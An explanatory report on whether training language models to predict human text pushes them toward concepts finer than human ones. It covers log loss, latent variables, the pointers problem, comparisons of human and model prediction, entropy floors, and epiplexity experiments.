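# Whether predicting human text rewards concepts finer than human ones

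## The question and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of human writing, adjusting it a little whenever its probabilities are poor. Nobody gives the network a list of verbs, countries or diseases, so any internal categories it develops are there because they helped with prediction.

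Researchers disagree about what kind of categories those are. Some argue that good prediction requires modelling whatever produced the text, including the writer's mind, their mistakes and the events they report, and that this eventually leads a model to draw finer distinctions than people do. Others argue that predicting text written by people for people keeps a model's concepts close to human ones, which this report calls the anchoring view. The answer affects whether people could tell a very capable AI system what they want from it.

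### Predicting the next token

Take an invented post on a health forum, cut off before its last word:

> Day three. Fever of 39.4, legs ache, my sister had the same thing last week. Doctor says it's only a

The next word in the post might be *cold*, *virus*, *bug* or, less probably, *flu*. Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Next-token prediction means assigning a probability to every token in the model's vocabulary, given the text so far. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes this loop as continuing until the model predicts a stop.

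Language models are usually trained to minimize log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over tokens. If the next token in the post was *cold*, a model that gave it a probability of one half scores 1 bit on that token, using logarithms to base 2. A model that gave it one quarter scores 2 bits, and one that gave it one in a hundred scores 6.6 bits. Log loss therefore penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and a model does best on average by giving each token its true probability in context. Researchers often convert the loss to perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 12 means that the model did as well as if it had been choosing evenly among twelve tokens each time.

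*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, uses "base model" to mean a language model trained only to predict text. Developers train the assistants that the public uses further, to give helpful answers and complete tasks. The argument about finer concepts concerns prediction alone, so base models give the cleanest test of it. A concept found only in a finished assistant could have come from the later training.

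### What the text leaves out

The forum post does not mention which virus the writer has. It gives no hint of whether the doctor ran a test, and little hint of whether the writer tends to exaggerate. Knowing these things would help predict the next word. Each is a latent variable, a quantity that the text does not state but that helps to explain or predict the text. The generating process is whatever produced the text, here a sick person, a doctor and a virus together. Marks and colleagues give an example from fiction, in which Linda asks David for a job reference without realising that he wants the job himself. A plausible continuation depends on what each of them believes and wants, and on what sort of story the implied author is telling.

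*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) treats text as the product of latent variables. It argues that next-token training makes a model's internal activity approximately a weighted sum of those variables' log-probabilities given the text. Some latent variables may have no everyday name, but the paper defines a concept as a latent variable whose every value matches a "distinct, human-interpretable semantic attribute", such as tense or sentiment. This definition is a reasonable starting point for building tools to read a model, but it cannot help settle whether models have concepts that people lack, because it excludes such concepts.

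An ontology is the set of variables and categories that a person or model uses to represent the world. Good predictions do not determine which ontology produced them. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from an old observation by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine that two models can agree on every prediction and differ completely in their internal structure.

### Finer and cross-cutting

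The model's variables L refine a human category H if H = g(L) for some function g, so anyone who knows L can work out H. They are finer than H if they also separate cases that people put in the same category.

If no such g exists, then at least two cases have the same L but different human labels. This can happen because the model's categories are coarser than people's, as when it has a single category for all respiratory infections. It can also happen because the model's categories are cross-cutting, meaning that they separate some cases that people group together and group together some that people separate.

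Suppose people sort patients into *cold* and *flu*, and a model sorts them by virus. Whether the model's categories are finer than theirs depends on how people use the two words.

| Patient | Virus (the model's category) | Illness | Human label if people go by type of virus | Human label if people go by severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | rhinovirus | mild | cold | cold |
| Ben | seasonal coronavirus | mild | cold | cold |
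| Chloe | influenza A | mild | flu | cold |
| Dev | influenza A | severe | flu | flu |
| Ella | influenza B | severe | flu | flu |

If people label illnesses by type of virus, each virus has only one label and g is a short lookup table. The model makes the same distinction people do and adds two more, one among the colds and one among the flus. If people label by severity, Chloe and Dev have the same virus but different labels, so no function of the virus can return the correct label for both. How well the virus predicts the label can vary. For example, if people call seven in ten influenza A cases *flu* and the other three *cold*, knowing that a case is influenza A still leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about its label, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss.

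Whether a model's concepts count as finer than human ones also depends on what L includes. A model that tracks both virus and severity can use them to compute the human label, which is based on severity. Its concepts therefore count as finer, even though its virus category alone cuts across the human category. So finding one unfamiliar variable inside a model doesn't show that the model lacks the familiar one.

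Wentworth and Lorell work out when someone can be sure in advance that g exists. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two observable parts of the world. Each agent has a latent variable that accounts for all the dependence between the two parts. Alice's variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, exactly when each part of the world is enough by itself to determine Alice's. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets this condition, since any sizeable chunk of the gas gives the same reading.

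The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met, and one of their examples happens to include a finer variable. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes which side came up more often, and then does it again. The two batches nearly always have the same majority side, so the theorem applies approximately, and the bias determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits. A person who thinks in terms of biases can therefore nearly always tell which category a person who thinks only in "mostly heads" and "mostly tails" would use.

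That guarantee doesn't cover *cold* and *flu* in the severity-based sense if the two parts of the world are the forum writer's symptoms and her sister's, because the same virus can make one sister ill enough to stay in bed while barely affecting the other.

### Why the answer matters

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, gives the main reason this question matters. He models a person as an idealised agent who has a picture of the world and chooses the actions with the best expected results. Most of the variables in that picture are latent, such as the trees, cars and other people that the person infers from the light reaching their eyes. People's values depend on these inferred things. They want others to be happy, not just to look happy, and they want this even for strangers they will never meet.

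To serve such values, an AI has to find the variables they depend on, which are part of the human model of the world. Some may correspond to nothing outside that model, as in Wentworth's example of a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. The pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables, in the world or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and what "correspond" means. An AI that adopts the human model also adopts its errors, but a better model may contain nothing the values apply to.

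Suppose someone asks an AI to reduce the number of people who get the flu. If the AI has finer categories, it can apply g and count the right cases. If it has only a category for the virus, and people use *flu* to mean severe illness, it has no variable for what the person wants reduced. If it reduces influenza A infections instead, it will spend part of its effort on people like Chloe. Wentworth does not think every human concept has this problem. "Tree" picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and he expects even an alien with a radically different picture of the world could recognise it.

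A later post, Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), discusses how much depends on this. He argues that if human concepts have no faithful translation into a strong AI's ontology, people cannot even get the AI to follow instructions as they mean them. If most of the concepts do translate, and the translation is not too long, the usual technical approaches become options again. Length matters because the definition of "finer" doesn't limit how complicated g may be, and building an enormously long translation into a system would require very high precision.

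Wentworth gives the pessimistic case a probability of perhaps 10–20%, and attributes that case to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. The first commenter under the post expects the mismatch to vary by concept, and thinks an AI might well have something close to "electron". The commenter expects less overlap on concepts tied to action, and least on those whose boundaries depend on how the thinker itself works, such as "easy to understand". The commenter counts human values among these.

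### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments about prediction and concepts tend to slide between four claims:

- The score rewards a variable, in that a model that tracked it would have a lower log loss.
- A trained model learns that variable.
- The model predicts text better than people do.
- The model's concepts are finer than people's.

A reward for tracking the virus behind the forum post does not ensure that any model will track it, because real models have limited size and data, and the posts may contain too little information to identify the virus. The prediction score also does not describe the model's internal computation. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction without making them think about reproduction when they do arithmetic. And when a model does learn a variable, people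 may already use it, as doctors do when they sort respiratory infections by virus.

A model that predicts text better than people do doesn't necessarily have finer concepts either. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people make 18,530 guesses at the next token in passages of web text. They were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, a leading model of 2020, was right 56% of the time, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Some of the gap may exist because tokens are awkward for people to guess, since it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. Even if the whole gap reflects better prediction, it would be odd to conclude that such a small model had finer concepts than the people it beat.

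*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) attributes much of language models' advantage over people in predicting text to memory. Its example is "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", which continues with "Tupelo". A reader who cannot finish the sentence still has the concepts of a city and a birthplace, and lacks only the fact. Training exposes models to far more facts. Oh and Linzen compare the 15 trillion words used to train Meta's Llama 3 with the 100 million at most that a typical English-speaking child has met by the age of 12. Models also keep all of a long text available as they predict, which helps when a name reappears after thousands of words. Neither knowing more facts nor having more of the text available requires a concept that readers lack.

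The word "fine" can also mislead when it describes probabilities. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) compares language model probabilities with results from the cloze task, in which people fill in a missing word and researchers count the answers. The model probabilities better predict how much effort readers spend on a word, partly because a survey of ordinary size cannot distinguish the probabilities of two words that hardly anyone offers. A model could make these finer distinctions in probability while using entirely ordinary categories.

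Finer concepts do not guarantee better prediction. A virologist has finer categories of infection than most forum writers, but would probably still be worse than a small language model at predicting the next token in their posts.

### The two positions

Those who expect finer concepts start from the fact that many different things produce text. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), imagines the transcript of a student questioning a physics professor. Predicting the professor's answer accurately means predicting the silent thoughts about physics that came before it. Yudkowsky has also argued that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. The predictor also doesn't need to resemble the people it predicts. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*,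 in the same supplement, describes an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a bar as an individual. She does not become drunk, and her predictions would get worse if she did. On this view, a model that keeps improving will track more and more about writers, their errors and the events they report, until its variables go beyond the concepts humans have. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* likewise expects a model's ontology to move further from the human one as the model becomes more capable.

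The anchoring view starts from the fact that people chose nearly every token the model has to predict, in languages whose categories grew up to suit human purposes. If people say *flu* for severe illness, a model that tracked only the virus would predict the word *flu* badly, and the log loss would push it back towards severity. A more general reason is what Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, that most human concepts are compact summaries of the information in one part of the world that matters far away from it, and that many kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same summaries. Marks and colleagues report that assistants such as Anthropic's Claude reuse for their own character the internal representations that the model formed of people and fictional characters during pre-training. In another comment under Wentworth's 2024 post, a reader points out that people can be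 predicted with little computation by treating them as pursuing goals, and expects an efficient predictor of human behaviour to contain human values as fairly explicit variables.

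## How much the training score pays for a finer variable

Both positions depend on how much log loss falls when a model draws an additional distinction. Information theory gives the exact reduction for an ideal predictor, which knows the true probabilities given whatever it tracks.

Let S be a coarse summary of the text so far, and let T be a finer summary that determines S. For the forum post, S might be how ill the writer is, and T might be how ill she is together with which virus she has. A predictor that tracks only S does best by giving each token its true probability given S. Its average log loss is then the entropy of the next token given S, or H(next token | S). A predictor that tracks T has an average loss of H(next token | T), and the difference is

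> H(next token | S) − H(next token | T) = I(next token; T | S)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits T adds about the next token for someone who already knows S.

This quantity is never negative, so extra detail cannot hurt an ideal predictor. It is zero exactly when the extra detail never changes the next-token probabilities. If two strains of influenza A led to the same symptoms and the same posts, telling them apart would not improve a model's predictions. The formula has no term for what people know or which categories they use.

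Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, calls a summary of the context predictive sufficient if the true next-token probabilities are a function of it. A model with such a summary can reach the lowest possible loss, so a more detailed internal state cannot reduce the loss further. If a model's state merges contexts that have different next-token probabilities, the model has excess loss, because later processing of that state cannot separate the contexts and the model must use one blended set of probabilities for all of them.

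Hong also proves that an invertible linear change to a model's internal coordinates leaves its predictions unchanged if the output layer changes to match. Log loss therefore determines which distinctions a model needs, but not which variables it uses to represent them.

Predictive sufficiency concerns one token at a time. Knowing the virus may not help predict the next word but still help three sentences later, when the writer reports a test result. Training averages the loss over all tokens, so a variable's value is the average amount by which it reduces the loss per token, including the tokens where it makes no difference.

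### A worked example

Suppose the context of a post has narrowed the next word to *cold* or *flu*, and the two are equally common overall. Writers choose mainly by severity, using *flu* for 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. The virus also has a small effect. In severe cases, writers with influenza say *flu* 95% of the time and writers with other viruses 85%. In mild cases, the figures are 15% and 5%. All four groups are equally common, and the details of the post reveal both severity and virus.

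| What an ideal predictor tracks | Probability it gives the likelier word | Average log loss (bits) | Saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 1.000 | 0 |
| Virus only | 55% | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Severity only | 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Severity and virus | 95% or 85% | 0.448 | 0.552 |

Tracking severity lowers log loss by 0.531 bits each time the choice comes up. Adding the virus lowers it by only another 0.021 bits, about 1/25 as much. Tracking the virus alone, which cuts across severity, would lower it by 0.007 bits. When people's own category drives their choice of words, tracking that category lowers log loss far more than tracking the virologist's, which supports the anchoring view. But a model that already has the human category still gains a little by refining it, and the opposing argument relies on that small gain.

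Savings shrink quickly as distinctions get finer. If a probability p splits into two equally common cases with probabilities p + d and p − d, the saving is about d² / (2p(1 − p) ln 2) bits for small d. Halving d cuts the saving to a quarter. Splitting 90/10 into 91/9 and 89/11 saves 0.0008 bits. The same one-point shift saves more near certainty. Splitting 99/1 into 100/0 and 98/2 saves 0.010 bits.

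How often a variable helps matters as much as how much it saves each time. If writers choose between *cold* and *flu* once in 10,000 tokens, severity saves an average of 0.0000531 bits per token and the virus refinement saves 0.0000021. A variable such as the writer's dialect might save only 0.001 bits at a time, but if it did so at one token in ten, its average saving would be nearly twice that of severity.

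### What a model of limited size learns first

The training text contains ample evidence for the virus distinction, even though using it lowers the loss by only two millionths of a bit per token. Each use gives an ideal learner an average of 0.021 bits of evidence that the distinction is real. After about 480 uses, or 4.8 million tokens, the evidence favours it by about a thousand to one. Llama 3's training text is millions of times longer than that. A real network is limited more by having to find the variable through many small adjustments and fit it in alongside everything else that lowers the loss.

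In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer a simple theory of what a network learns. They assume that knowledge comes in separate skills, each of which a network either has or lacks, and that the k-th most used skill helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1). In the simplest version, every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on each token where it helps, and networks learn the most used skills first. Once a network has learned n skills, its loss above the floor is proportional to n^−α. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network twice as large learns twice as many skills. If every skill needs the same minimum number of examples, a skill used half as often needs twice as much text.

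One test of the idea used an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask asked whether a particular set of three digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks came up much more often than others, following a power law. As the networks and the training set grew, the networks learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. Each subtask went from unlearned to learned fairly abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

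Michaud and colleagues also measured loss on about 10 million tokens of real text, using several models from Pythia, an open family that EleutherAI trained on the same text at different sizes. The loss dropped suddenly at one model size for some tokens, but for most it fell at several sizes, which on their theory means that several skills each help a little. So the toy problem shows that the mechanism can work, and the language results are consistent with it but don't rule out other explanations.

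For the forum example, the theory gives a rough estimate of how late a network learns the virus refinement. Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 for Pythia. With that exponent, if networks learn skills in order of total saving (frequency times saving per use), a skill with 1/25 of another's total saving comes about 20 times further down the list, and a network needs about 20 times as many parameters to learn it. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) points out that this measurement left out the floor and that including one changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two. Doubling the exponent reduces the 20 to about 16.

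Other theories give different waiting times. In the "Domino" model of *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), a network learns tasks one after another, and the number learned grows in proportion to training steps. Once its turn comes, a rare skill takes no longer to learn than a common one. The paper reports that this fits published scaling exponents somewhat better, but does not claim that the model fully describes them. Skills may also depend on each other. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A model could also learn a finer category late, then, if it has to build it on the coarser one.

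*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) followed a 1.7-billion-parameter model through training. The model's predictions from short stretches of text soon neared their final quality, while its predictions from thousands of characters improved much more slowly. A model may therefore learn a variable late in training if inferring it takes a long passage, even if the variable helps predict many tokens.

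### The floor under the score

An ideal predictor stops gaining from finer distinctions once its summary of the context includes everything that helps predict the next token. Its loss then equals the entropy of the next token given all the preceding text. This minimum loss depends on how unpredictable the text is, and there is no reason for it to match the loss people would achieve.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used human guessers to estimate how predictable printed English is. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he had a person guess a text letter by letter, trying again until they got each letter right. In one passage of 102 letters and spaces, the person guessed 79 correctly on the first try and needed more than five guesses for only eight. Errors tended to come at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways.

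Shannon then took samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and varied how much of the preceding text the guesser could see. With 100 letters visible, the first guess was right 80 times in 100.

These counts give an upper bound on the entropy. A machine could copy the person's ranking of the possible letters and always give each rank a probability equal to how often it turned out right, such as 80% for the first choice and 7% for the second. Its average log loss would equal the entropy of the guess counts, and no predictor's average loss can be below the true entropy of the text. Shannon obtained an upper bound of 1.3 bits per letter this way. A second formula, which gives the lowest entropy compatible with the same counts, put the lower bound at 0.6. He had proved the lower bound only for an ideal guesser, but rough calculations convinced him that it also held for human guessers. *Express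 Your Doubts* (2025) stresses that the guesser chooses letters and never states probabilities, which is why the game yields only bounds.

The 1.3 bits therefore measures how well people predicted text using one guessing method, and a better predictor could get a lower figure. A language model's loss is also an upper bound on the entropy of text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) measured a model's loss at 3.7 bits per token, or roughly 1 bit per character.

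Scaling laws offer another way to estimate the floor. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then fit a curve to their losses and extrapolate. The best-known curve, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, is

> L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. The last two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, which leaves E. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) explains that Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted E as the entropy of natural text.

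Later fits give reason to distrust any single value of E, which varies with the kind of text and the formula used. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports 1.857 for Wikipedia and 1.367 for Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written text. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) found a substantial E with the 2022 formula and one near zero with an alternative called Farseer. One reason the paper gives for preferring the lower figure is that a long enough passage usually has only one continuation in the data. This is weak support, because a passage that appears once has only one recorded continuation, no matter how many ways its writer might have continued it.

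Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) estimated the floor for recent web pages at 0.46 bits per byte, with a range of 0.38 to 0.48, in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. A byte is one character in plain English text. The whole range is below Shannon's lower bound, but Shannon used a different text, and the models could use up to 1,024 tokens of context while his guesser had 100 letters.

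More context seems to keep improving predictions over long stretches of text. Scheibner and colleagues found that the loss on web text was still falling slowly after about 10,000 characters, though on poetry it seemed to level off. One explanation they consider is a latent variable shared by the whole passage, which a model can estimate more precisely with more context. If so, the text must be very predictable once the variable is known, with less than half a bit of uncertainty per character.

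The gap between a model's loss and the floor measures how much all finer distinctions together could still lower the loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show this for calibrated models, where tokens given a 70% chance come next 70% of the time. For such a model, the gap equals the mutual information between the next token and the full context, given the model's own prediction. This is the formula from the start of the section, with the model's prediction as S and the full context as T. Calibration seems to hold approximately in practice, since the corrections they tried on 45 public models reduced the loss by less than 0.34%.

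Their measurements imply that much reducible loss remains. The largest model in the open Delphi family, with 9.7 billion parameters, had a loss of 0.64 bits per byte. Given their range for the floor, between a quarter and two-fifths of that loss is above it. That is roughly 0.8 to 1.3 bits per token, as much as several hundred thousand refinements like the virus one would save. A model could remove some of this loss by learning more facts, such as where Elvis Presley was born, rather than finer concepts.

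Most of this shortfall is also common to models of the same size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared three copies of the Delphi model trained from different random starting points. They estimated that combining many such copies would recover only about 9 to 14% of the shortfall, because the rest is information that all the copies miss.

### People and models on the same text

In an experiment by Shlegeris and colleagues, GPT-3 guessed the next token correctly nearly twice as often as people did, which is good evidence that human performance doesn't limit how well models can predict text. Practice made little difference to people's scores. Seven participants made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%. GPT-3's lead is also unlikely to come from memorising the test passages, because the open models the team checked did about as well on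 text held out from their training collection as on text from it.

The researchers could not tell why the gap was smaller on whole-word tokens, which made up 62% of the total. One possible reason is that word fragments are awkward for people, and another is that people are better at ordinary words. Keeping only whole words also removes many rare names, and language models have far more information than people about how common each name is.

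A guess shows only which token a person thinks most likely, but log loss depends on the probability assigned to the real token. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with 54 participants, to estimate human perplexity. Participants read a passage and saw two candidates for the next token, the real one and one from GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model. They estimated the chance that a given candidate was the real one by choosing one of eleven values, from 1% to 99%. Each answer gives a ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, and enough ratios for the same passage give an estimate of the probability people would assign to the real token.

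From 1,640 such comparisons, the researchers estimated that people had higher (worse) perplexity than GPT-2 small, even when only whole words were counted. The estimate is rough. The method uses so few alternatives per passage that it tends to make any predictor look better than it is. On the other hand, eleven options let people express a probability only coarsely, some participants found the scoring hard to follow, and people are poor at stating calibrated probabilities.

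This last problem raises the serious objection that models may beat people because they estimate better how often people use each word, and not because they draw any distinction that people miss. In the forum example, suppose a virologist tracks both severity and virus but is too cautious, and says 75% and 65% where the true figures are 95% and 85%. Her average loss is 0.62 bits. A model that tracks only severity, and correctly assigns 90%, has a much lower loss of 0.47 bits despite its coarser categories.

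The objection applies most strongly to the second experiment, because participants had to give probabilities. It applies less to the first, where they only had to name the most likely token, but even there the answer will often depend on knowing which of two near-synonyms is more common.

Shannon's method removes part of the problem. It uses only the order of a person's guesses and assigns the best-fitting probability to each place in that order, so people aren't penalized for being bad at stating probabilities. They also guess single letters instead of tokens. In *Entropy of Ukrainian*, Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) repeated the game with 184 volunteers and 136 sentences from recent news articles. Players saw the first 70 characters of a sentence and guessed the rest. The researchers also measured the loss of base models on the same articles, which appeared after the models' training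 data ended.

The human guesses gave an upper bound of 1.20 bits per character. Google's Gemma 3 had a loss of 0.98 with 1 billion parameters and 0.72 with 27 billion. The comparison was not exact, because the human players' text was all in capitals and had no punctuation, while the models' text had ordinary capitalisation and punctuation.

The human figure also depends heavily on which sessions count. Lavreniuk and colleagues discarded the worst 65%, taking poor scores as a sign of low effort, along with a few sessions that looked suspiciously good. The bound would have been 1.83 bits if they had kept the poor sessions. Keeping only the best fifth lowers it to 0.90, which is better than the smallest Gemma model but worse than the largest. Choosing the best sessions also selects for lucky guesses, and some players reported that they could look the sentences up online.

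These results make it unlikely that models outperform people only because people state probabilities badly. Simple word counts can't explain the advantage either. Shannon calculated that a predictor using only the frequencies of English words would face about 2.1 bits of uncertainty per letter, well above the 1.3 he obtained from a person who could see the preceding 100 letters. A model therefore has to use context to predict better than people. But it might use the same categories as people, with a more accurate count of which words go with each, and neither accuracy nor perplexity would show whether it does this or has finer categories.

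## Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that nothing in the training task limits a model trained on human writing to the ability of the writers, though many people expect it to level off there. (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models.) Predicting a text can be harder than writing it because the predictor has to work out what comes next, which the writer could choose freely.

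Yudkowsky's first example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves, such as "8633, 89, 97". The person who made the list only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the rest. That is easy for 8633, but nobody knows a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer when each prime has 300 digits. A model that can't factor the product can do little better than spread its probability over all 300-digit primes, which gives a log loss of about 990 bits on the first prime, compared with at most 1 bit if it could factor, because either prime could come first. Yudkowsky does not expect GPTs to manage this, but he argues that the score would keep rewarding the ability to factor long after a model had matched the person who made the list.

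A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, called a hash, that looks random. Computing the hash is quick, but for a good function no known method can recover the text from it. Anyone can therefore write a page of hashes, each followed by its text, by writing the texts first. A model predicting the page in order gets each hash before its text, so it would have to recover the text from the hash to predict it.

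One commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* uses the example of a hash followed by its text to distinguish predicting text from producing a convincing imitation. A program could produce a matching pair by choosing a text, computing its hash, and printing the hash first. This doesn't help in next-token training, because log loss depends on the probability the model gives to the hash and text actually in the document. Unless the model can break the hash function, it does best by treating all possible characters in the hash as equally likely and then predicting some ordinary text. If it generates a page this way, the hashes and texts won't match.

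Writers also have more time. Someone may spend an hour on a rap verse, choosing the last rhyme first and writing towards it. A language model has to predict each token in a fixed number of processing steps, which Yudkowsky puts at roughly 200 for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he wrote. The comparison is loose because the model gets a new set of steps for every token, but it cannot go back and revise a prediction.

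Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, quote a more familiar example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Sutskever says that when a murder mystery is about to name the criminal, a model that can predict the name must have worked out who did it from the evidence. Finzi and colleagues add that the mystery's writer need not have worked this out, since writers can choose the murderer first and invent clues to fit.

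If there are six equally likely suspects, a model that can't tell which one is guilty loses 2.6 bits on the culprit's name. Ruling out three of them saves 1 bit, and solving the case saves nearly all 2.6. Over a novel of 100,000 tokens, saving 2.6 bits comes to 0.000026 bits per token, about half of what tracking severity saved in the forum example. A correct prediction is also weaker evidence of reasoning from the clues than Sutskever suggests, because a model might have learned which sort of character is usually guilty.

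Predicting a text is only sometimes harder than writing it, a qualification that AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* includes. Plenty of text is easier to predict than to write. For example, a model can finish "as a matter of" without knowing anything about the writer's reasons.

Texts often give an outcome before its causes, and Tom Shlomi, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, argues that this is why a predictor may need to outdo the process that produced the text. Shlomi grants that it would have no need to if causes always came first. Some chess records, for example, name the winner before listing the moves, and Shlomi thinks a good enough predictor could play superhuman chess if given the heading "White wins". Another commenter, titotal, doubts that this would produce such strong play, arguing that a model trained on human games would mostly model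 the psychology of human players and lose badly to a program built to win.

### Measuring what a limited predictor has to learn

The formulas in the previous section describe an ideal predictor with unlimited time. Such a predictor can factor any product in Yudkowsky's list to get the primes, so the list isn't difficult for it. Finzi and colleagues therefore define information relative to a predictor with a time limit T.

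Take a dataset X and consider every program that can both compute the probability of a dataset and draw samples, within time T. Among these, let P\* be the one that minimises

> length of the program in bits + average of log₂(1 / probability the program gives to X)

The first term at the minimum is the *epiplexity* of X, short for epistemic complexity, which measures the regularities worth learning within the time limit. The second is its *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random. We can picture the sum as the length of a message that sends someone the data, starting with a program that captures the regularities and followed by the details the program fails to predict.

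A long run of coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, since no program predicts the flips better than one that gives each side probability one half. A sequence that alternates 0 and 1 forever has little of either. A good pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed of k bits into n bits that no reasonably fast test can distinguish from coin flips. For an ideal predictor, the output contains only k bits of information. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a predictor limited to polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length, the same output has nearly n bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity.

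They also prove that the order of the data can matter, using a one-way permutation, which is a reversible scrambling that is easy to compute and hard to undo. A polynomial-time predictor needs more bits in total when the scrambled version comes before the original than when it comes after. An ideal predictor would need the same number in either order.

To measure these quantities in practice, Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how many bits it would take to describe what the networks learned. Their simpler estimate is the area between the falling loss curve and its final level. For a more rigorous estimate, they train a student network on the output of a teacher network and add up the differences between their predictions. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, but the two tend to rank datasets in the same order.

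In one experiment, models were trained on chess records that gave either the moves and then the final position, or the final position and then the moves. Predicting the position from the moves only requires following the rules, while predicting the moves from the position requires inferring how the game might have reached it. With enough compute, the models that saw the position first had a higher loss and a higher estimated epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, both groups solved chess puzzles equally well, but the position-first models had learned something that made them clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

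### Three experiments

The next three experiments each use data from a very simple program, so it is clear what the program does and what more a predictor has to do.

Two of them use elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues applied Rule 30, one of the 256 possible rules, four times to a row of 32 random cells. They then trained a model to predict the final row from the starting row with h cells deleted.

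Making this data only requires applying the rule and deleting h cells. To predict it, a model must work out which of the 2^h ways of filling the gap agree with the part of the final row it has seen. The total loss fell to h bits, the minimum possible, because nothing reveals the h missing bits before the final row begins. But the compute needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h. A network that ran every candidate through the rule and dropped the ones that failed would show the same growth, though this explanation cannot be confirmed from loss curves alone. Hiding more cells raised the estimated epiplexity as long as h was small enough for the model to succeed.

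The Markov chain experiment is less demanding. A Markov chain over eight symbols picks each symbol at random, with odds that depend only on the symbol before it, so a table with eight rows describes it completely. For each sequence, the researchers drew a new table and generated 512 symbols from it. They then gave the model the table with h rows missing, followed by the sequence.

A model given the full table only needs to look up the right row, but without the table it has to estimate the rows from what it has seen so far. If A has followed C in 30 of 40 cases, A should get a probability of about three quarters after the next C. When some rows are missing, the best predictor looks up the rows it has and estimates the others. The trained models learned to look up rows first and to estimate them later, and they reached the loss that this combination allows. Estimated epiplexity was higher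 with some rows missing than with all or none missing.

The generator always has the whole table, so it never estimates a row. The model nevertheless learned to estimate rows from the generator's data. This is good evidence for the core of Yudkowsky's claim, and it did not take an exponential amount of compute, unlike the Rule 30 case.

Rule 54 produces small patterns that move along the row and interact when they collide. A predictor with plenty of time can find the state many steps ahead by applying the rule repeatedly, which takes only a short program. One with less time can learn the common patterns, how fast they move and what happens when they meet. This takes a longer program that runs faster.

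Finzi and colleagues compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that wrote out the intermediate rows. At small compute budgets, the direct models did better, and their estimated epiplexity grew with compute. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity of the best predictor dropped. The researchers think the step-by-step models had probably found the simple rule, while the direct models had learned moving patterns and collisions. They inferred both explanations from loss and estimated program length.

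They expect such a drop to be rare outside toy problems. A short program that simulated the physics behind human writing might exist, but no real computer could run it. They therefore expect that adding compute, within any realistic range, will reveal more structure in text.

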